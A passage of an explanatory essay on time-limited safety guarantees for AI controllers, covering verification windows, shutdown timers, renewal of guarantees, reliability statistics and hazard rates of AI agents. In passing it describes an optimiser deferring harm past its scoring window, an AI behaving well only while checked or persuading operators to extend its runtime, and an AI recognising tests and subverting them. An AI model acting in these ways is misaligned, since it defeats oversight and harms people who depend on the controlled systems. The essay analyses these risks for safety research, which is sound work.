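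V also tends to grow with the window, because longer plans take longer to check. On a laptop, Mehmood and colleagues could simulate one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At this speed, a program that simulates fifteen aircraft one after another needs about 16 seconds to check a one-minute plan, but the system chooses a new command every two seconds. The aircraft would remain safe on their stored plan, but the decision module would rarely approve a new one in time. Running the simulations in parallel would shorten the check.

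Simpler systems are much easier to check. For seven robots moving on a plane, the same laptop took about two milliseconds to calculate every position they could reach within twelve steps (3.6 seconds of motion), allowing for small random disturbances. The range of possible positions widened with time, partly because a stored list of commands can't react to errors. A longer window therefore also makes the decision module reject more plans.

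### Preserving a long-term probability

A fast system may not have time to simulate a whole journey to safety before every action. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, a paper co-authored by Yorie Nakahira, do most of the calculation in advance. For each state, they compute the probability F that the system will stay safe over a long period. While the system runs, the controller considers only the next instant, but it has to choose an action that satisfies

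expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε))

Here ε is the tolerated risk and α sets how quickly F may approach its limit. Suppose ε is 10% and α is one. If F is 95%, the controller may let it fall by at most five percentage points per unit of time, and if F is 91%, by at most one. At 90% F may not fall at all, and at 85% it must rise by at least five points per unit of time. These rates are averages over the random disturbances.

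Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above 1 − ε and the controller always satisfies this condition, the average of F never falls below 1 − ε. For the drone, F might be the probability of staying out of the water for the next ten minutes. F would drop sharply as the battery approached the minimum charge needed to get home, so a controller that looked only one second ahead would still turn the drone back in time.

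In Wang and colleagues' first simulation, the state was a single number that started at 3 and counted as safe at 1 or above. Random disturbances changed it, and the controller took the riskiest action that its rule allowed. With the new rule, the average long-term probability of safety stayed close to 90%. Three existing rules, which restrict only the immediate future, failed to keep it high. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures largely to small risks that accumulated.

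The second simulation contained a trap much like the drone's. Once the state reached 1.5, the controller could no longer influence the system, which drifted into the unsafe region. The state was still safe at 1.5, so rules based only on immediate safety did not require the controller to avoid it. With these rules, the probability of long-term safety fell to zero, while the new rule kept it at about 80%.

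This is below the 90% in the listed settings, possibly because the theorem assumes the controller can always satisfy the condition, which is impossible inside the trap.

The controller looks only a short way ahead, but F is calculated over a longer period. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues show that F solves an equation built from the model's dynamics and the size of its random disturbances. They also estimated F by simulation, using 10,000 runs for each estimate. Both methods require the model to be accurate for the whole period that F covers.

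The method therefore saves computation while the system runs but doesn't extend the predictability horizon. If the model underestimates the wind, F is too high, and the controller tries to preserve a probability higher than the true one. Far beyond the predictability horizon, F may also be nearly the same whichever action the controller takes.

The theorem is also limited when harm is irreversible. After such a harm, F stays at zero whatever the controller does, so the controller can no longer satisfy the condition. If the hazard rate is constant, the average of F therefore eventually falls below any fixed positive threshold.

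### When no safe state exists

A stopped car is usually in a safe state, but stopping takes time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. A verifier can require that these 75 metres always stay clear. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a backup plan that steers the car to the side of the road and stops it. But in a tunnel without a hard shoulder, another vehicle might hit the stopped car from behind. The safest plan there may be to drive slowly to the exit, which could take two minutes instead of five seconds and would require predicting traffic over that time.

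A power grid can't stop safely, because switching it off causes a blackout. The backup controller has to keep balancing supply and demand until engineers take over. Suppose it follows simple rules and has enough battery energy for four hours. If engineers can take over within one hour, running on the backup controller counts as a safe state. After ten years of AI control, the engineers may be out of practice and need six hours, so the same controller would only delay the blackout.

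If an AI publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus, no backup controller can retrieve every copy. People might not fall ill until years later, and a verifier that checks only for illness would approve every window until then. The verifier therefore has to count the publication itself as harm. Developers can hold every text for two days before release so that it can still be stopped, but someone has to recognise the dangerous ones in that time.

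Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant that releases a toxin whose harm builds up gradually, so that people fall ill twenty years after exposure. A daily check for illness would pass about 7,300 times before the first case. By then, a backup controller could stop the release but not undo the exposure.

The verifier can do better if the world model tracks the total dose that residents have received and any state with a dose above a set limit counts as unsafe. With a limit of 100 units and a release of 0.05 units per day, the AI would have to stop after 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Each check would still cover only one day, but it would take into account the dose from all earlier days. However, someone must already know that the substance is toxic and roughly how much is dangerous. Learning this about a new substance may take twenty years, which is the long timescale that the daily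 checks were supposed to avoid.

For irreversible harm, the specification has to forbid the last step that someone can still prevent, which may come long before anyone suffers. Finding that step takes some knowledge of the distant future, but not necessarily a detailed forecast. For example, we can know that publishing instructions for making a virus is dangerous without predicting who will use them.

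### Why an optimiser may delay harm

The drone's operator might simply have forgotten about the battery. An AI that optimises its score within each window can cause delayed harm much more systematically, because any harm it pushes past the end of the window doesn't lower its score.

Suppose the grid AI has to decide every morning whether to repair a worn transformer, which would otherwise fail within three months and cause a large blackout. The developer scores each day separately:

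| Decision | Cost today | Blackout risk today |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the transformer | £20,000 | 0.005% |
| Postpone the repair | £0 | 0.001% |

The repair increases today's risk because engineers have to take a line out of service, so postponing it is cheaper and appears safer every morning until the transformer is about to fail. A verifier with a daily limit of 0.002% would even forbid the repair. The AI could therefore let the transformer fail without intending to cause a blackout.

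An optimiser may even accept a larger harm in order to delay it, as the chess program did with its pawns. If the AI can choose between a small blackout today and a large one next week, a daily score favours the large one.

Selection during training can have the same effect. If developers test thousands of controllers for a day and keep those that cause no harm, they will keep some that only postpone harm along with those that prevent it. The more controllers they try, the more likely they are to find one that passes by delaying harm until after the test.

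Requiring a safe state at the end of each window removes much of this incentive. If the definition of a safe grid includes transformers in good condition, the AI can no longer postpone the repair indefinitely. But an optimiser will tend to save money on whatever the definition omits, so the definition has to be more complete than it would for a system that isn't designed to cut costs.

### Agents with a shutdown timer

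An AI that cares about the distant future might have a stronger reason to exploit short checks. It could behave well in every checked period while preparing for a time when nobody checks it, or it could persuade its operators to let it run longer. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposes to remove that motive with a *shutdown timer*. The agent's reward does not depend on anything that happens after the timer expires, so the agent gains nothing by running longer or influencing later events.

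The timer is part of how developers score an agent while they optimise it, not a switch that cuts the power. Dalrymple hopes the resulting agent will ignore the distant future and put considerable weight on shutting down gracefully and on time.

Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, uses time limits at two levels. The main agents run for a few days, after which people decide whether to redeploy them. These agents give most tasks to narrower agents with much shorter limits, and use their own models to decide whether to redeploy those. Dalrymple estimated only about a 30% chance that the whole plan would work in time.

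Dalrymple also notes that the argument fails if training produces an agent that pursues something other than its reward, which researchers call an *inner alignment failure*. Such an agent might care about what happens after the timer ends, even though its reward doesn't depend on it. He relies on formal verification to prevent this. A proof about the agent's behaviour could help whatever the agent's aims are, but it would cover only the effects that the world model includes.

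Training can also weaken the timer if later results influence how developers adjust earlier agents. Dalrymple agrees that a similar arrangement, in which an agent decides whether to pause, works only if no learning signal flows back from the agent that continues afterwards. In the grid example, suppose the developers train Monday's agent partly on how well Tuesday's agent performs. Monday's agent may then learn to influence what happens on Tuesday, even though its own reward officially ends at midnight.

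A more basic limit is that an agent with no reason to cause harm after its timer expires also has no reason to prevent it. If the drone's timer expires after 30 seconds, a crash at second 31 does not count against the agent. On the grid, a series of one-day agents could each postpone the transformer repair, even if none of them tried to deceive anyone or avoid shutdown.

Developers can give the agent credit for the condition in which it leaves the system. This still follows the rule about the timer, because they can measure the batteries and transformers when the timer expires. For example, they could deduct £1,000 for each day of wear on a transformer. A £20,000 repair that removes 90 days of wear would then be worth £90,000 to today's agent. But the deduction has to reflect how much the wear will matter over the coming months. At £100 per day, the repair would be worth only £9,000, and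 every agent would again leave it to the next.

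## What can each renewal of a guarantee rest on?

If the operator of the hypothetical power grid renews the AI's guarantee every morning, the verifier can start from that morning's battery levels and weather. But it still uses the same world model and specification as the day before. Any error in them that has not yet caused trouble carries over into the new guarantee, so the operator needs some other reason to trust them, most obviously that nothing has gone wrong so far.

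### Permission that runs out

When an AI's limited deployment ends, Dalrymple and colleagues want operations to shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the AI has passed verification again. On a power grid, stopping the AI means handing over to a backup controller. Without an end date, the AI would keep running until somebody noticed a problem and decided to stop it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the AI while it runs and disabling it if the world model appears inaccurate. Ammann keeps this idea in ARIA's rewritten thesis as an extra layer of defence. Software would compare new observations with the model and report anomalies that might affect safety. The operator could then withdraw permission before it expires.

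In the Open Agency Architecture, which Dalrymple discusses online under the name davidad, people decide on renewals for the main agents, and the main agents decide on renewals for the narrower ones. One human decision every three days comes to about 3,650 decisions in thirty years, which people could plausibly make with care. But if the narrower agents ran for one minute each, a main agent would make 4,320 decisions between two human ones, too many for people to review individually. If the main agent's model omits ice on power lines, all 4,320 decisions share the omission.

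### What a new check can notice

Renewal is good at correcting errors about the present state. Yesterday's forecast of the battery level may be 10% off, but this morning's measurement replaces it, so the error doesn't grow from day to day.

A new check can also reveal that the world model is wrong about something that happens often, but it can easily miss an error about something rare. Suppose the model assumes that gas turbines respond within two seconds and that a certain relay jams once in 100 years. If the turbines respond a thousand times a day and have become slower, the operator will see this by the evening. If the relay actually jams once in ten years, the operator has only about a 10% chance of seeing it jam in the first year. And if a jammed relay causes a blackout, the operator won't discover the error until the blackout has happened.

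Faults this rare are common in software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A daily check would pass about 1.8 million times, on average, before such a fault caused an error.

A proof does not remove this kind of doubt, because the proof or its assumptions may be wrong. Strigini (2025) gave an example in a workshop talk. Suppose a developer claims to have proved that the probability of a mishap is one in ten million per mission. We are 90% confident in the claim, and if it is wrong, the probability might be one in 100. The probability we should act on is then

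90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This total is ten thousand times the proved figure, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the main claim. Proving an even smaller number would barely lower it. A weaker claim that still holds if the main one fails would help much more. If other evidence supported a one in 10,000 probability of harm when the main claim fails, the total would fall to about one in 100,000.

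*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be. Repeating the same assessment every day would not have helped. Safe operation can reduce doubt about an assessment, and the question is by how much.

### What does a harmless record prove?

Suppose an AI has a constant hazard rate λ that nobody knows. The probability that it causes no harm for t hours is e^(−λt). If an analyst starts with no idea of λ and treats every value as equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives the probability of another s harmless hours after t harmless ones:

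∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half. This is Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result: with little prior knowledge, t hours without a failure give roughly even odds of another t hours without one. The odds are only rough because they depend on which prior is used to express ignorance. Another common prior, which gives more weight to low hazard rates, puts the probability at 71%.

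Even odds are far from a limit of one in ten thousand. To bring the probability of harm in the next window down to that limit, the harmless record has to be 9,999 times as long as the window:

| Next window | Harmless record needed |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 14 hours |
| 1 hour | 14 months |
| 1 day | 27 years |
| 1 year | 10,000 years |

Dividing the future into shorter windows does not improve the odds. After t harmless days, the probability of getting through the next day without harm is t/(t + 1), through the day after that (t + 1)/(t + 2), and so on. The product of these probabilities over the next t days simplifies to t/(2t), which is still one half.

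Developers could use the time to find and repair faults, but the returns diminish. When Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system, they found that total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs remove faults that caused failures less often. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. An operator who updates the AI every month therefore can't simply add up the months of operation across versions as evidence that the latest one is safe.

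### Building confidence one period at a time

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how aircraft certification might work as a series of limited steps. Flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, which could never justify confidence in the more than 62 million flights the Airbus A320 family had made by 2014. But regulators may initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass safely, they support confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

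Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence each step can justify. Let P be the probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have a fault, it fails with some unknown probability q each time it is used. After n safe uses, the probability of at least one mishap in the next m uses is at most the highest value, over all possible q, of

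(1 − P) × [(1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The numerator is the probability that the system is faulty, gets through the first n uses and then fails in the next m. The denominator is the probability that it gets through the first n uses. The worst q is somewhere in the middle, because a system with a high q would probably have failed already, and one with a very low q will probably get through the next m uses too.

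If P is 92%, the probability of a mishap stays below 5% for a period five times as long as the safe record so far. After two safe months, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that the next ten will be safe too. An analyst who started with no knowledge of the system's safety would put the chance of ten more safe months at 17%.

Another advantage is that the total risk from design faults never exceeds 1 − P, however often the operator renews the guarantee, because a faultless system never fails. Doubt about whether the system has design faults, like the doubt about the drone's weight, does not add up from window to window.

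With P at 92%, however, the limit on the total is 8%, or 800 times the limit of one in ten thousand. Applying the formula to the grid shows how much prior confidence a daily limit of one in ten thousand would require, assuming that the AI acts many times a day:

| Harmless days so far | Prior confidence needed that the AI has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 99.96% |
| 10 | 99.7% |
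| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 12% |

An operator who begins with 97% confidence can justify running the AI on the 101st day but not on the 100 days before it. Somebody has to accept a higher risk at the start, or collect the operating record where a mishap would do little damage. For example, the AI could first run a small island's grid, or only propose commands for human engineers to approve. The record would then come from a different use of the system than the one the guarantee is meant to cover.

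A guarantee based on past operation runs out sooner when the number of copies grows. If a manufacturer adds vehicles to a fleet at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a record supports five times as much future driving as it contains, the fleet will complete that driving in only 1.45 times the period the record covers. Software can spread much faster than cars. If the grid AI runs on one grid for 100 days and the operator then installs it on 100 grids, they will complete the 500 grid-days that the record supports in five days.

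### When the record stops counting

The method assumes that the system and its use stay the same, and that every use has the same independent probability of a mishap. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may well hold for a heavy truck in a mine, but not for cars on public roads, whose makers change the software often. They also doubt that a complex machine-learning system can have a substantial probability of being faultless. For such systems, they suggest starting from confidence that the failure rate is below a very low bound. But this bound limits what the record can ever prove, so developers would have to keep improving the bound with other evidence.

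In this version of the method, a single mishap destroys all the confidence built up so far. That seems reasonable early on, when a mishap would be strong evidence that the system is worse than hoped. But over hundreds of millions of kilometres, even an acceptably safe fleet would have accidents, and Bishop and colleagues say their method is not yet adequate for that stage.

Delayed harm also violates the assumptions. A transformer that wears out a little every day becomes more likely to fail, so a long harmless record may mean only that the failure is near. The chance of harm can also change as the grid's customers and attackers change.

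The assumption is least safe for an AI that might behave well only while watched. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing can hardly rule out an AI that recognises the features of a test and acts to subvert it. If such an AI can tell when it is supervised, 1,000 harmless days under supervision are little evidence of how it will behave on day 1,001 if it is unsupervised.

Ordinary updates are a milder problem, and researchers have begun to calculate how much the record from before a change can still count after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle moved to new operating conditions with fewer difficult situations. The calculation starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle and 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old. After 200 driving scenarios without a failure in the new conditions, confidence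 in the vehicle is 84.4% if there is no earlier record, and about 89.9% if there were also 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old conditions. A longer record from the old conditions would add very little, because the initial assumptions limit how high the confidence can go.

According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), other researchers have extended such methods to changes in the vehicle itself, provided there are grounds to expect an improvement. The equivalent for AI would be an argument that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one. Such an argument is difficult to make when the new model can do things the old one could not.

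### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The calculation from ignorance assumed a constant hazard rate. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time people need to do it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard rate explains these results. A long task consists of many steps, and each step could end the attempt. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is then

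S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The version of the essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, adds that h is also the median *remaining* life at any moment. An agent that has worked for ten hours without failing would be as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one.

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. That implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes.

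In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the *Weibull distribution*:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents were mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too high. Ord was puzzled by this model too.

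The choice of curve matters most for very reliable performance. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two versions imply:

| Probability of success | Longest task if the hazard is constant | Longest task if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.99% | 8 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The last row is too uncertain to take literally. METR uses a different curve, which according to Ord fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. He concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain. A limit of one in ten thousand requires extrapolating much further beyond the data.

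An agent can also fail at a task without causing harm, as when it gives up on a program, or cause harm by succeeding, as when it completes a cyberattack. The figures therefore don't give an upper or lower bound on the probability of harm. They do show how little we can infer about rare failures from a success rate near 50%.

### A falling hazard may come from mixing tasks

METR's curves combine many different tasks, and this alone can make a constant hazard rate appear to fall. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half the tasks, which are hard, and a 2% chance on the other half, which are easy. In the first hour, 26% of all attempts fail. Most of these failures are on hard tasks, so easy tasks make up a larger share of the remaining attempts. The failure rate among remaining attempts therefore drops to 18% in the second hour and 3.6% in the sixth, although the agent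 has not become more reliable on either kind of task.

The same selection explains why a harmless record is reassuring. In the calculation from ignorance, λ never changes, but the probability of harm in the next hour falls as the record grows, because a system with a high λ would probably have failed by now.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot show whether the hazard falls during a task. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a curve of the type METR fits is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 0.09, so all three remain possible.

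Running each task several times gives more information than running it once. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is as hard as completing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rises during a task, two one-hour runs are easier than one two-hour run, because neither reaches the more dangerous later stage. If the hazard falls, they are harder. When the time to failure follows a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k, two runs of length t are as likely to both succeed as one run of length 2^(1/k) × t is to succeed.

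Zhao applied this to METR's published data. For the five most advanced models in the original set, the results pointed to a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR obtained the human working times. Zhao also cites work by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon was about 2.3 times shorter for succeeding four times out of four than for succeeding once. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

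These results assume that runs are independent and that a task that takes people two hours behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Runs launched together may share technical problems, which would make the hazard seem to rise, so Zhao compared runs from different batches. Human working time may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out.

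Some experiments measure the agent's performance at each step instead. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested language models on the simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. This effect persisted in larger models, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates a separate hazard for each of 20 steps, so it need not assume a constant hazard.

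Whether to start each renewal window with a fresh agent depends on whether the hazard rises or falls as an agent works. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing 16 hours of work, and the developer divides the work into 16 one-hour tasks, each with a new agent. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the chance that all 16 succeed is still 50%. If k is 1.6, the hazard rises over time, and the chance increases to 88% because no agent works into the riskier later hours. If k is 0.6, the hazard falls over time, and the chance drops to 12% because every new agent has to get through the riskiest first hour.

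We don't know whether harm follows the same pattern as task failure. A fresh agent would not see its predecessor's mistakes, but it also might not know that the transformer was making an odd noise yesterday.

### Expiry dates in current practice

AI developers have begun to borrow the *safety case* from other industries, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework in which the developer has to show that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a stated deployment window. Such an argument could therefore include a numerical bound with an end date, but the framework does not itself provide a bound for any actual system.

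Anthropic publishes risk reports periodically, so a newer assessment eventually replaces each old one. This is weaker than the expiry that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, because a late report does not by itself stop an AI from running. In September 2026 OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases for training. Renewal is especially hard during training, because the model keeps changing and a record collected last week comes from a slightly different system. Neither company seems to have published a numerical bound, with a set expiry date, on the probability of harm.

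Older industries often lack such a bound for software too. Aviation rules in effect limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But Bishop and colleagues report that Western aviation regulators do not require anyone to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure for design faults, including software faults, and instead require developers to follow good engineering practice. Britain's nuclear regulator does ask for statistical testing as part of the safety argument, but usually for systems that have less extreme requirements and are one layer of protection among several.

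An AI's permission to operate may also be better limited by amount of use than by calendar date. In the method of Bishop and colleagues, a record supports a certain amount of further use, so permission for the grid AI should run out after a number of grid-days. It should also end early if the developer updates the model, the AI moves to a different kind of grid, or monitoring shows that the world model is wrong. Somebody would have to enforce these conditions against an operator who would rather keep the AI running. ARIA hoped that its programme would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international consensus on this less likely.
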